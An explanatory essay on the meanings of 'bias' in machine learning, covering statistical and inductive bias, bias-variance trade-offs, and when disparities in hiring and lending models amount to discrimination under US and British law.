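# Intentional and unintentional bias in machine learning, and why harmful bias is hard to remove when human decisions are biased too

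## How a model learns from past cases, and what "bias" can mean

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use these programs to help make decisions about people, and critics often call the results biased. The charge is hard to assess, partly because "bias" has several meanings. It can mean favouring some things over others, which every such program does, often because its designers wanted it to. It can also mean treating groups of people unfairly, which can happen without anyone intending it.

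### Sorting job applications

Suppose an employer receives more applications than its recruiters can read and wants a model to rank the promising ones first. A model is a procedure, fitted to past cases, that turns facts about a new case into a score, a decision or a text. This employer needs a score for each applicant and a rule for choosing whom to interview based on the scores.

The employer starts by gathering the applications it received over some past period and whatever it recorded about the applicants. The computer then searches these records for the details that best separate the "good" employees from the rest, without being told in advance which details matter. Barocas and Selbst (2015) described this process as learning by example in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator for discrimination at work.

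Someone has to decide which details the computer may search through. A feature is a recorded fact about a case that the model may use, such as an applicant's years of experience or degree subject. Many relevant facts never become features, because nobody wrote them down or collecting them would cost too much. Designers also choose how finely to record a fact. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model that sorts temperatures into cold, temperate and warm, and so treats 13 and 22 degrees as identical. An employer that records experience only as "junior" or "senior" loses detail in the same way.

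A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability, according to *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, guidance for the US standards agency NIST (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). An application may state such a trait or include other facts that hint at it.

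The computer also needs a recorded answer, called a label, for every past case. The employer could label applicants by whether they were hired, which its files show for everyone who applied, or by whether they performed well once hired, which relies on managers' later reviews. The choice matters, but both are sensible readings of "a good applicant", and Barocas and Selbst told the regulator that reasonable people will disagree about such definitions.

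The employer wants to know whether an applicant would do the job well. We can call this the true outcome, and neither label quite captures it. Sometimes the label and the true outcome are the same. For example, a university that wants to predict which first-year students will graduate within six years can wait six years and check who graduated. In hiring, the label may record the true outcome badly or not at all.

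Now the computer can fit the model. In a linear model, one of the simplest sorts, each feature has a weight, a number that fixes how far the feature pushes the score up or down:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are one applicant's features, written as numbers, and the w's are the weights. The b is a starting value that applies to everybody. Google's glossary gives the example of an amusement park that charges 2 euros to enter and half a euro for each hour inside, so b is 2 and the weight on hours is 0.5. Engineers call b the "bias term". It has nothing to do with fairness, and Google warns readers not to confuse the two meanings of "bias".

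Nobody types in the weights. The computer tries a set of them, scores every past application, and measures how far each score falls from the label. A common method squares each gap and adds up the squares:

total error = Σ (scoreᵢ − labelᵢ)²

Squaring makes large misses count disproportionately, so a score off by three adds nine to the total, while one off by one adds only one. The computer then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this until further shifts make hardly any difference. "Error" here means distance from the label. If the label is "was hired", fitting moves the scores towards the employer's past hiring decisions, and if it is "performed well once hired", fitting moves them towards past reviews.

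*Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the best possible score under squared error. With unlimited data, it is the average label among all the people who share the same features, written E[Y | X = x], where X stands for the features and Y for the label. If the label is "was hired", the score is the share of such applicants who got the job. The chapter likens this to a lookup table, but no employer has enough data to fill one in, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Many new applicants will therefore match nobody in the archive exactly, and the model has to estimate their scores.

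To turn scores into decisions, the employer has to set a cut-off, the value above which an applicant gets an interview. In Google's example, a cut-off of 0.8 lets a score of 0.9 through and stops a score of 0.7. The glossary stresses that a human picks this number and that training does not produce it. If the employer raises the cut-off, fewer unsuitable applicants reach an interview, but more suitable ones are turned away. Once the cut-off is set, the employer can use the model on new applicants, who have features but no label yet. This relies on the new applicants resembling the old ones closely enough for the old patterns to hold.

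### The senses of "bias"

Asking whether the employer's model is biased can mean several different things, and specialists use the word no more consistently than the public. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, collected 6,520 papers on AI and bias and used software to group their abstracts by the words that tend to occur together. Of the 18 topics they kept, they classed only three as mainly social and ethical. In the topics about algorithms, bias was typically a statistical inefficiency to reduce or a setting to tune. These results are rough, since grouping by vocabulary cannot show what each author meant, and the two people who judged whether a topic concerned bias agreed only 75% of the time. Still, many researchers who write about "bias" are clearly not writing about unfairness.

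Most uses of the word "bias" fall under four senses. In statistics, bias is a systematic error in an estimate. A kitchen scale that always reads ten grams too high is biased in this sense. If you weigh the same flour twenty times, the average will still be about ten grams too high, because averaging cancels most of the random variation but not the constant error. Formally, the bias of an estimate is its average value over many repetitions minus the true value. Bias of this kind makes an estimate inaccurate, but it implies no moral wrong. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, tentatively traces the idea that statistical bias is bad to the statistician Ronald Fisher.

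Machine-learning researchers have long used "bias" in a different sense, for a preference that lets a learner generalise beyond the cases it has seen. Someone who finds a café shut on two Mondays in a row concludes that it closes on Mondays, although the evidence fits equally well with it having closed on those two dates only. Preferring the weekly rule is an inductive bias, and without some such preference past cases would give no guidance about new ones. Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses* quotes, includes "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the observed cases.

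The employer's linear model has an inductive bias, since it can only combine features by weighting them and adding them up. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) gives another example, methods that assume cases close together belong to the same group. According to *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the term, people in the field used to usually mean inductive bias when they said "bias", but they no longer do.

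Bias can also mean a departure from a moral or legal standard. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied this sense to computing in 1996, when they wrote of systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives an example without machine learning. In the 2020/2021 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned online pupils to virtual classrooms alphabetically. The boards fell behind in hiring teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late.

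Stinson compares this with an exam hall that held about 80 students from the end of the alphabet, all but one of them Asian. Their desks and lighting were as good as everyone else's, so the sorting did not disadvantage them. Both cases used the same rule, but only the school boards' use of it deprived people at the end of the list of something valuable. Discrimination is, roughly, a wrongful disadvantage tied to a protected characteristic. Stinson counts the Toronto case as accidental discrimination because the boards unfairly denied pupils two weeks of schooling based on their surnames, which acted as a stand-in for race.

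Bias can also mean a person's prejudice. A teacher who gives lower marks to pupils with foreign-sounding names is biased in this sense, even if the teacher sincerely believes that only the writing counts. Schwartz and colleagues describe the biases that affect human decisions as usually implicit and unconscious.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, propose a single definition meant to cover all of these uses. They define bias as deviation from a standard, and the kind of bias depends on the kind of standard. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is employment in the United States, where women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on how the gap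 arose and what the right share would be, neither of which can be determined from the percentages. Such a gap is a disparity, which means a difference in results between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is unfair.

The definition may be too broad. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that it would make every crime a case of bias, since every crime deviates from the law. They prefer the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account, in which something is biased if it breaks a symmetry that matters in the context. A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, and a racially biased employer breaks a symmetry in how it treats applicants. This account doesn't count a crime like burglary as bias, and it fits ordinary speech better. Under either account, someone evaluating a hiring model should say what standard the model is supposed to have violated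 before arguing about whether the violation is bad.

The employer's model could be biased in some of these ways and not in others. Its scores might run too high for every applicant, a statistical bias that puts no group at a disadvantage. It will certainly have an inductive bias. The list of people it recommends might break employment law even though everyone who built it meant well. Stinson argues that where bias lies in a system is a separate question from who is responsible for it, so we can learn little about the model from the programmers' good intentions.

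### Two questions

Designers put some kinds of bias into a model on purpose, and users often welcome it. Schwartz and colleagues mention online shops whose software models customers' implicit preferences to show them things they will like. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) points out that what looks biased in one setting may be intended in another. Deliberate weighting is a designer's choice to make a model favour some features, errors or answers over others. Harmful bias is a systematic and wrongful disadvantage to a group, though people dispute which disadvantages are wrongful.

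The other question is why harmful bias persists when the people who supply the data are biased, and whether their bias makes it as hard to remove as many people suppose. Employers have turned to machine learning partly because they hope it will limit the influence of individual prejudice. Barocas and Selbst told the regulator that this hope has good grounds, but they also warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that imperfect data can allow algorithms to "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers". The people who check and correct a model's results may also be prejudiced.

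## Weighting that designers choose on purpose

Designers have to build an inductive bias into a model, because past cases alone cannot determine what it should predict about new ones. Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980.

### Why past cases are not enough

Suppose an employer records whether each applicant has a degree, relevant experience and a good reference. These three yes-or-no facts allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant. A rule for predicting who will do the job well must answer yes or no for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The employer has already hired people of five kinds and knows how well they did the job. Only 2³ = 8 rules fit all five results, one for each combination of answers for the three kinds it has never hired.

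For any of those three kinds, four of the remaining rules predict yes and four predict no. The employer's records can't show which rule is right, since all eight fit them perfectly. More hiring would help, but not enough in practice, because 30 yes-or-no facts make over a billion kinds of applicant, and no employer will meet more than a tiny fraction of them. To predict anything about the rest, the computer needs some other reason to choose one rule over another.

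Waters and Honenberger list some of the reasons Mitchell thought useful, including knowledge of the subject and of the data's source, and a preference for simple and general rules. An employer who assumes that experience never counts against an applicant is using knowledge of the subject. Human eyesight relies on similar assumptions. Johnson's example in *Varieties of Bias* (2024) is a flat picture of a shaded circle, which people see as a bump or a hollow because their visual system processes images as if light comes from above.

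David Wolpert published the best-known form of the "no free lunch" theorems in 1996. They show, roughly, that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases if you average over every rule that might govern those cases. In the hiring example, whatever a method predicts for an unseen kind of applicant, four of the eight remaining rules make the prediction right and four make it wrong. A method that favours simple rules therefore averages 50%, and so does a method that always predicts the opposite.

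Some methods still work better than others in practice. The average in the theorems counts every rule as equally likely. If that were true, the answer for each unseen kind of applicant would be as unpredictable as a coin toss, and experience would be useless. But applicants with similar records often perform similarly, and methods that assume so usually beat methods that don't. The theorems show that no method is best for every problem, so a method's success depends on how well its assumptions fit the problem. Gordon and desJardins proposed a framework in which a computer chooses these assumptions by searching among possible biases.

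Waters and Honenberger point out that Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but not that more bias is better or that every bias is better than none. One of the eight remaining rules is wrong about all three unseen kinds, and an employer who followed it would have done better to make no prediction. The argument also doesn't support the idea that unfairness is inevitable, because needing a preference among rules doesn't mean needing a preference for men over women.

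### Accepting bias to reduce error

Designers sometimes also accept statistical bias, like that of a kitchen scale that always reads exactly ten grams too high. A second scale might be right on average but typically off by 30 grams in either direction. The average squared error is 10² = 100 for the first scale and 30² = 900 for the second, so most cooks would be better off with the biased scale.

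Models can stray in the same way. If the employer had happened to receive a different set of applications, the computer would have found different weights and given the same applicant a different score. Variance measures how widely the scores scatter across such samples. Take all the applicants who share the features x, and let f(x) be their average label, the best possible score under squared error. Then:

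expected squared error = (average score − f(x))² + variance of the score + σ²

The first term is the squared bias. The last term, σ², is noise, the scatter of labels among people whose recorded features are identical. No model that uses only those features can remove it. The formula comes from splitting the gap between a new label and the score into three parts: the label minus f(x), f(x) minus the average score, and the average score minus the actual score. Squaring their sum gives three squares and cross terms. The cross terms average to zero because the first and last parts each average zero and are independent of each other.

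Designers can therefore reduce the total error by adding a little bias, provided that this removes more variance. Suppose a lender wants to estimate how often borrowers in a small town default. It has made four loans there, and two borrowers defaulted, which suggests a rate of 50%. The national rate is 5%. Four loans are very little evidence, so the lender adds 20 notional loans that default at the national rate, which means one default among them. The estimate becomes:

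(2 + 1) / (4 + 20) = 12.5%

This estimate is biased on purpose, because it pulls every town's rate towards 5% whether or not the town resembles the rest of the country. The table compares the two methods for towns with different true default rates, assuming four loans in each town. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, in percentage points.

| True default rate | Typical error using the four loans alone | Typical error after adding 20 notional loans |
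|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.9 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 37.7 |

The biased method is more accurate whenever the true rate lies between about 0.6% and 33%. If the national rate is 5%, that range probably covers most towns, but the method does badly in a town where half of all borrowers default. It also does badly where defaults are very rare. If nobody in a town ever defaults, the estimate after four loans will still be 1/24, or about 4%, and residents may pay more for credit than their own record warrants. The distortion shrinks as the number of real loans grows. With 400 loans and 200 defaults, the same 20 notional loans would give an estimate of about 48%.

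The number 20 is also a choice. Adding 200 notional loans would bring the estimate down to about 6%, while adding two would leave it at 35%. To choose the number, a sensible lender would look at how much default rates differ between towns where it has made thousands of loans. If they hardly differ, it should give the national rate a lot of weight.

Engineers can trade more bias for less variance in many other ways, such as discarding extreme cases, limiting model complexity and stopping the fitting early. Waters and Honenberger note that variance is most troublesome when data are scarce or noisy, or when new cases may not resemble the old ones. They add that the bias is worth having only because it reduces variance, so a method with equally low variance and less bias would generally be preferable.

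### Targets, features, costs and constraints

Designers also have to decide what the model should predict. A lender could label past loans by whether the borrower repaid in full, or by how much money the loan made. The two labels can favour different people, since a borrower who often pays late may be profitable because of late fees.

Choosing features is partly a moral and legal decision. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London discuss information that would improve a prediction but that the law forbids designers to use. If designers leave it out to meet the legal standard, the model departs from a statistical one.

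Designers also decide which errors matter more. Suppose a bank checks card payments for fraud, and a missed fraud costs it ten times as much as a false alarm. Call the cost of a false alarm 1, and let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. If the bank flags the payment, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If it lets the payment through, the expected cost is 10p. The bank should flag the payment when letting it through would cost more:

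10p > 1 − p, which gives p > 1/11

The cut-off is therefore about 9%, or 1 in 11. Among 110 payments that each have a 1 in 11 chance of being fraudulent, about ten will be frauds and 100 will be honest. Flagging them all causes 100 false alarms, and letting them all through misses ten frauds. These outcomes are equally bad because each missed fraud counts as much as ten false alarms. If both errors counted equally, the cut-off would be 50%. With the 9% cut-off, a payment with a 15% chance of fraud gets flagged even though it is probably honest.

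A spam filter usually needs the opposite bias, because losing a job offer in the junk folder is worse than seeing one more advertisement. If losing a genuine message is ten times as bad as letting spam through, the filter should junk a message only when the probability of spam exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Both calculations assume that the probabilities are accurate, for example that about 15% of the payments scored at 15% are fraudulent.

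Designers cannot learn from the records how much worse a missed fraud is than a false alarm. A bank that counts only its own losses may treat a missed fraud as ten times as bad, while a customer whose card has just been declined at a supermarket might choose a much lower ratio. Even perfectly accurate estimates of the probability of fraud would not settle this disagreement.

Finally, designers may forbid certain results whatever the model predicts. Danks and London describe an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it from firing at apparent enemies near a UNESCO-protected historical site. The module is meant to make the weapon act differently than it otherwise would. Companies also impose a preference deliberately when they train chatbots to refuse certain requests.

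### Is every preference a bias?

Whether these choices count as bias depends on what the word means and, for Danks and London, on which standard we apply. They imagine a self-driving car trained only on roads in Pittsburgh. It may match driving there perfectly but still be biased relative to driving across the United States. They also consider a car that protects its passengers ahead of other people in a crash. We would call this car biased if we think all lives should count equally, but not if we think a car may put its passengers first, and more data about crashes would not settle which view is right.

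Thomas Kelly starts from a similar idea in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), describing bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. This definition excludes random errors but includes some systematic ones that seem innocent. Johnson gives the example of someone who always pronounces the logician Gödel's name as "girdle", which breaks a norm of pronunciation every time, though hardly anyone would call it a bias. Kelly responds that he wants to capture what is theoretically important about bias, even if the result departs from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

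Kelly's idea of symmetry, that we should treat like cases alike, helps with the mispronounced name, which doesn't involve treating like cases differently. But it leaves open which similarities matter. The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always blames the attacking player for certain collisions that the defender caused. The reviewer thinks the referee is incompetent rather than biased, because the referee does this to both teams equally often. But the referee still treats attackers worse than defenders, and a player who spends the whole game attacking might well complain of bias.

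Waters and Honenberger apply Kelly's symmetry account to AI and ask separately whether a given bias is acceptable. A bias can be unacceptable because it makes the model inaccurate, treats people unfairly, or violates a valid standard of reasoning, such as the laws of probability, but other considerations can outweigh any of these reasons. Under their approach, a model can have many biases that need no correction, such as predicting more prostate cancer among men than among women.

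Antony (2022) points out that you can bias a coin by bending it slightly, and that there is nothing inherently wrong with a biased coin. But it would be unfair to secretly use one to decide which team starts a match.

The spam filter is a harder case because it treats advertisements and letters from friends very differently. Danks and London's definition permits a standard of delivering all mail, and by that standard the filter is biased. If the standard is to sort mail correctly, the filter is biased only when it makes systematic mistakes. On the symmetry account, an advertisement and a letter from a friend differ in the respect that matters, so treating them differently breaks no relevant symmetry. A filter that junked genuine messages in Polish more often than those in English would break one, and most people would call it biased.

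A lender might give better scores to applicants with higher incomes. To someone who cares about the chance of repayment, two applicants who differ only in income probably aren't alike, so the lender isn't biased. Someone who thinks everyone should have the same access to credit will say that the two are alike and that the lender treats them unequally. On the symmetry account, the two sides disagree about whether the applicants are alike, but the account can't be used to decide who is right.

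A critic might object that definitions this broad turn every preference into a bias, so calling an employer biased is no longer much of a complaint. The review of Kelly's book gives the example of a basketball team that hires better players over worse ones, which nobody regards as bias. Kelly can avoid this result by arguing that the players are not relevantly alike. Waters and Honenberger have more trouble avoiding it, because they also describe preferences in general as asymmetries and all unequal treatment as bias. Danks and London accept that calling something biased is "uninformative" until someone names the standard.

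Philosophers disagree about whether the word "bias" has a neutral sense. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) doubts that it does. If Berker is right, calling a lender biased always implies criticism, and a harmless weight on income is not a bias. In a reply, *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly denies that every neutral use of the word is a misuse.

Johnson defends an even broader view than Kelly's, on which a bias is whatever guides a choice between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. This is similar to Mitchell's tie-breaker. Kelly replies that many typical cases of bias don't involve such gaps in the evidence, which seems right. For example, a father refereeing his daughter's match may see her foul clearly and still not call it.

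I would not expect this dispute over the word to settle any dispute about a lender or an employer.

It matters whether a preference is wrongful, and a broad definition of bias can make that question easy to avoid. Waters and Honenberger worry that people will dismiss warnings about harmful systems by arguing that bias is inevitable and often good. Bias is inevitable only in the sense that every model must have some preference, which doesn't justify any particular one.

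### A useful weight with unequal effects

People may still object to the lender's preference even if there are good reasons for it. Suppose the lender chooses to count income, and the fitted score rises by two points for every extra $1,000 a year. Incomes average $40,000 in one ethnic group and $30,000 in another, and the groups match in every other feature. Their average scores will differ by 20 points, although the lender never recorded anyone's ethnicity and applies the same weight to everybody. If incomes are spread similarly around the two averages and the lender uses a single cut-off, it will turn down a larger share of the poorer group.

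The weight a lender gives to income may also be accurate. If people with lower incomes default more often, a lender that ignored income would refuse some applicants who would have repaid and accept others who would not. But a lender can have a sound business reason for a weight, and no wish to hurt anyone, and still refuse one group far more often than another. Whether this lender discriminates depends on how well income predicts repayment, what the law requires, and what makes a disadvantage wrongful.

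## When bias is discrimination, and when it is intentional

Suppose that the lender's applicants differ only in income, that incomes in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, and that the cut-off is an income of $25,000. The lender will then turn down about 7% of the richer group and 31% of the poorer one. The disparity is large, but we can't tell from the percentages alone whether the lender has discriminated.

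### Disparity and discrimination

Calling a disparity discrimination requires evidence of how it arose and whether it can be justified. The US Supreme Court required such evidence in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most workers on the packing line were nonwhite and most of those in other jobs were white. The Court held that this contrast did not make a case against the company, because it didn't show how many qualified nonwhite people had been available for the other jobs. The workers also had to identify the particular hiring practice that kept them out.

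Friedman and Nissenbaum made a similar distinction in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), with the example of an automated credit adviser. They don't consider the adviser biased if it denies credit to people who consistently fail to pay their bills, since a credit company has good reason to avoid such customers. But it discriminates unfairly if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, because a surname has no bearing on whether someone deserves credit. The weight the lender puts on income falls somewhere between these two cases, because income does bear on repayment but also differs between the groups.

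Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. If the lender took ten points off the score of everyone in the poorer group, it would discriminate directly. It instead counts income the same way for everyone, so it can discriminate only indirectly, unless it chose income to keep the group out.

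Accurate statistics do not excuse direct discrimination. The Los Angeles water and power department once made women pay about 15% more into its pension fund than men, because women live longer on average and so draw more pension. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII.

Accuracy matters much more when a rule is neutral. British law allows an employer to defend such a rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In US employment cases, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If similar tests applied to our lender, it would want to show that income predicts repayment well. A critic would look for another measure, such as a record of paying rent on time, that predicts repayment equally well but leaves a smaller gap between the groups.

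### What makes discrimination wrong

Legal tests don't explain why discrimination is wrong, and philosophers give several answers. One is that it disrespects people. Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, which means treating them as having lower moral worth. A school principal who seats pupils on different sides of a hall by race demeans some of them even if the seats are equally good, while seating them by surname demeans nobody. Hellman thinks that whether an act demeans people depends on what it means in its society, so the principal's private thoughts don't determine it.

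The lender asks everyone for their income, which few people would take as an insult to an ethnic group. Benjamin Eidelson's version in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) might give more reason to fault the lender, because it includes a duty to take people seriously as individuals. If an applicant has paid rent on time for ten years and the lender could easily find this out, judging the applicant by income alone looks careless. But the account is hard to apply to cases like the Toronto virtual classrooms, where nobody seems to have held the late-starting pupils in contempt.

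Another view is that discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a version of it in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014). On this view, a lender can do wrong without any ill will. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, that person may lose the chance to buy a car, and with it a job. But a borrower who defaults also suffers, and if income predicts default, ignoring it would put more people in the poorer group into debts they can't repay. Judging the lender would require estimating both harms, and where people go when it turns them down.

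The harm account is harder to defend when discrimination happens to do no harm. If a landlord rejects a tenant because of race and the tenant finds a better flat the next day, most people would still say the landlord acted wrongly.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's example suggests a third answer, that discrimination is wrong because it is arbitrary, resting on something irrelevant to the decision. On this account, the lender isn't discriminating wrongfully if income predicts repayment. But the same reasoning would justify charging women more for pensions in Los Angeles, because sex was relevant to the cost. That practice was unlawful and, to many people, unfair. Not every arbitrary choice is discrimination, either. An employer who hires only people in green socks chooses arbitrarily but doesn't wrong any group we normally worry about.

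Hellman has more recently argued that we have a reason not to compound earlier injustice by using a wrong someone has suffered as the basis for making them worse off again. In Hellman's example, an insurer charges more to women whose partners have beaten them. The risk is real and the insurer did not cause it, but the higher premium adds to the harm the violence has already done them.

On this account, how we judge the lender depends on why the poorer group earns less. If employers have kept its members out of well-paid jobs, refusing them loans because of their low incomes compounds that injustice. If its members are younger on average, there may be no injustice to compound. The lender can't tell which explanation is right from the incomes and repayments in its files.

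Critics can object that this duty would apply to almost everyone, since banks, universities and insurers all make decisions based on facts that past injustice has shaped. Hellman treats the duty as one reason that others can outweigh. That makes the duty more plausible, but less useful to a lender that wants to know whether it may keep the weight. It also leaves open whether lenders or taxpayers should pay to correct unequal incomes.

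I find the compounding account the most helpful in the lender's case because it explains why an accurate and relevant weight can still trouble people. Under all four accounts, the verdict doesn't depend on whether the lender meant to disadvantage anyone, though disrespect is easier to show if it did.

### Harm with and without intention

In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired people to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified Americans. It said that one applicant had applied twice with identical details except for the date of birth, and was offered an interview only for the application with the more recent date. The company denied wrongdoing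 and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the facts.

If the allegation was true, this bias was harmful and deliberate. It needed no machine learning, since a programmer can write an age limit in one line. Other examples from earlier in the discussion fill the remaining combinations:

| | Designers intended it | Designers did not intend it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | iTutorGroup's alleged age limit | Toronto's late start for pupils with surnames beginning with Z |
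| **Not harmful** | A spam filter that would rather let an advertisement through than lose a letter | An exam hall that happened to seat Asian students together |

Intentional and unintentional biases can each be harmful or harmless, so knowing whether someone intended a bias doesn't tell us whether it does harm, or vice versa.

Intention comes in degrees, though the table treats it as a yes-or-no matter. A lender might aim at the disparity because it dislikes the poorer group and wants fewer of its members as customers. Another lender might feel no hostility and use the disparity only as a means to profit. It believes that the group defaults more often, so it picks features that will filter out the group's members.

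A lender can also foresee the disparity and accept it. It tests the model, sees refusal rates of 7% and 31% for the two groups, and keeps the weight on income because the model predicts well. The lender isn't aiming for the gap and wouldn't mind if it disappeared. A more careless lender might never run the test, although anyone who knew the groups' average incomes could have guessed the result.

Finally, designers cannot foresee some effects when they build a system. Friedman and Nissenbaum call bias "emergent" when it appears only after people start using a system, for instance because its users have changed. They discuss a program that matched new American doctors with hospitals and served married couples poorly. Its designers built it when few women trained as doctors, so few couples took part.

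These grades can change while the model stays the same. A lender may have been unable to predict a disparity, but if it discovers the disparity a year later and carries on as before, it has accepted it.

American courts treat discrimination as intentional when a decision-maker adopts a rule because of its effect on a group, not when they merely foresee that effect. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that put military veterans ahead of everyone else for many government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators almost certainly knew the law would favour men. The Court upheld it because they had not adopted it to hold women back. For the same reason, a lender that sees the gap and keeps its weight on income would probably be safe from a charge of intentional discrimination.

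That line gives people with bad intentions a reason to hide them. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst describe "masking", in which a prejudiced decision-maker uses a model as cover. Any flaw that can enter a model by accident, they argue, can also be put there on purpose. An employer that wants fewer women could define a good employee as one who often stayed late, leave out features on which women do well, or train the model on records from a branch where few women lasted. Each of these looks like an ordinary design choice, but the resulting model would select fewer women.

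Masking is direct discrimination, but it is hard to prove because the employer can hand over a model that contains no mention of sex. Evidence might come from emails about the plan, or from earlier versions of the model that the employer discarded for recommending too many women. Masking is probably rarer than accidental bias, because a prejudiced manager has easier ways to reject people than commissioning software, but successful cases would be hard to detect and count.

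### Whose intention counts

Intention is harder to establish when a training algorithm sets a model's weights. The vendor that built the model, the employer that bought it, and the managers whose past decisions became its training labels may all have wanted different things, and perhaps none of them knew what the model would favour.

In a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, Judge Rita Lin put a hypothetical case to the company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes a vendor that sells employers a screening tool, knowing it will reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening.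 Lin reasoned that if the law covered only employers, nobody would be liable, even though someone had plainly intended the result.

Lin answered that a vendor can count as an employer's agent if it takes over a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet vendor does not do this, even if an employer uses its software to filter out everyone over 40. Lin also saw no reason to distinguish between a tool that rejects candidates and a person who does the same job. This closes the gap when the vendor has a bad intention. But if neither the vendor nor the employer knows about the effect, there may be no present intention.

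In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court held an employer responsible when a biased supervisor set out to get someone dismissed, even though a different manager made the final decision. This doctrine probably doesn't extend to managers whose biased reviews trained a model. A manager's prejudice in marking down a colleague in 2015 may have caused the model to reject a stranger in 2026, but the manager did not intend that rejection.

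### Proxies that nobody chose

A model can also infer a protected characteristic that its designers deliberately withheld. It can do this through a proxy, a feature that carries information about the characteristic. A person's postcode, for example, may indicate their race. Designers who choose to use postcodes in order to exclude a racial group discriminate directly. Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about how to classify cases where the model finds the proxy without its designers choosing it.

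Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for neutral practices that harm a protected group and are useful to a firm at least partly because they do so. Suppose the law bars an insurer from using genetic tests. Its model links expensive claims to membership in an online support group for carriers of a cancer-related mutation. Nobody programmed the model to look for genes, but membership is useful to the insurer because it indicates who carries the mutation.

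Prince and Schwarcz classify this as a form of disparate impact. They argue that models will tend to find such proxies whenever a forbidden characteristic predicts the outcome and the firm has no more direct data that would predict it as well. They also consider the usual remedy weak, because a firm can often defend a neutral practice by showing that it predicts something the business cares about, and these proxies predict well by definition.

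Their definition helps distinguish the lender's weight on income from a weight on surnames. If people with higher incomes repay more often within each ethnic group, income is useful for a reason other than ethnicity. A surname is unlikely to predict repayment within a group, so a model that relied on it would probably be using it to tell the groups apart. A postcode may be useful for both reasons, since it can reflect local job losses as well as race.

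Gabbrielle Johnson argues that an algorithm uses a feature as a proxy if discrimination against a protected group explains why the algorithm selects the people it does. Johnson does not require anyone to have intended the proxy, since a model may sort people by race without anyone planning it. Johnson also argues that correlation alone is not enough, since income, height and taste in music all correlate with protected characteristics.

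This fits a model that marks down graduates of women's colleges because past recruiters marked down women. It is less clear how far back the explanation may go. If employers once shut an ethnic group out of good jobs, that discrimination partly explains why its members have lower incomes today, and so why the lender refuses them. On a generous reading of Johnson's test, the lender is using income as a proxy for ethnicity, but on a stricter reading it is only measuring people's ability to pay.

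Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth go further in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), arguing that some biased algorithms discriminate directly under British and European law, whatever their makers intended. They rely partly on *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people of state pension age swim for free at its pool, and that age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay 75p.

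The council wanted to help pensioners, who often have little money, and nobody accused it of hostility towards men. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still found direct discrimination by three votes to two. The majority held that a good motive was no defence and asked whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. He would not have, since a woman of 61 swam for free. The council's rule did not mention sex, but it used pension age, which was different for men and women.

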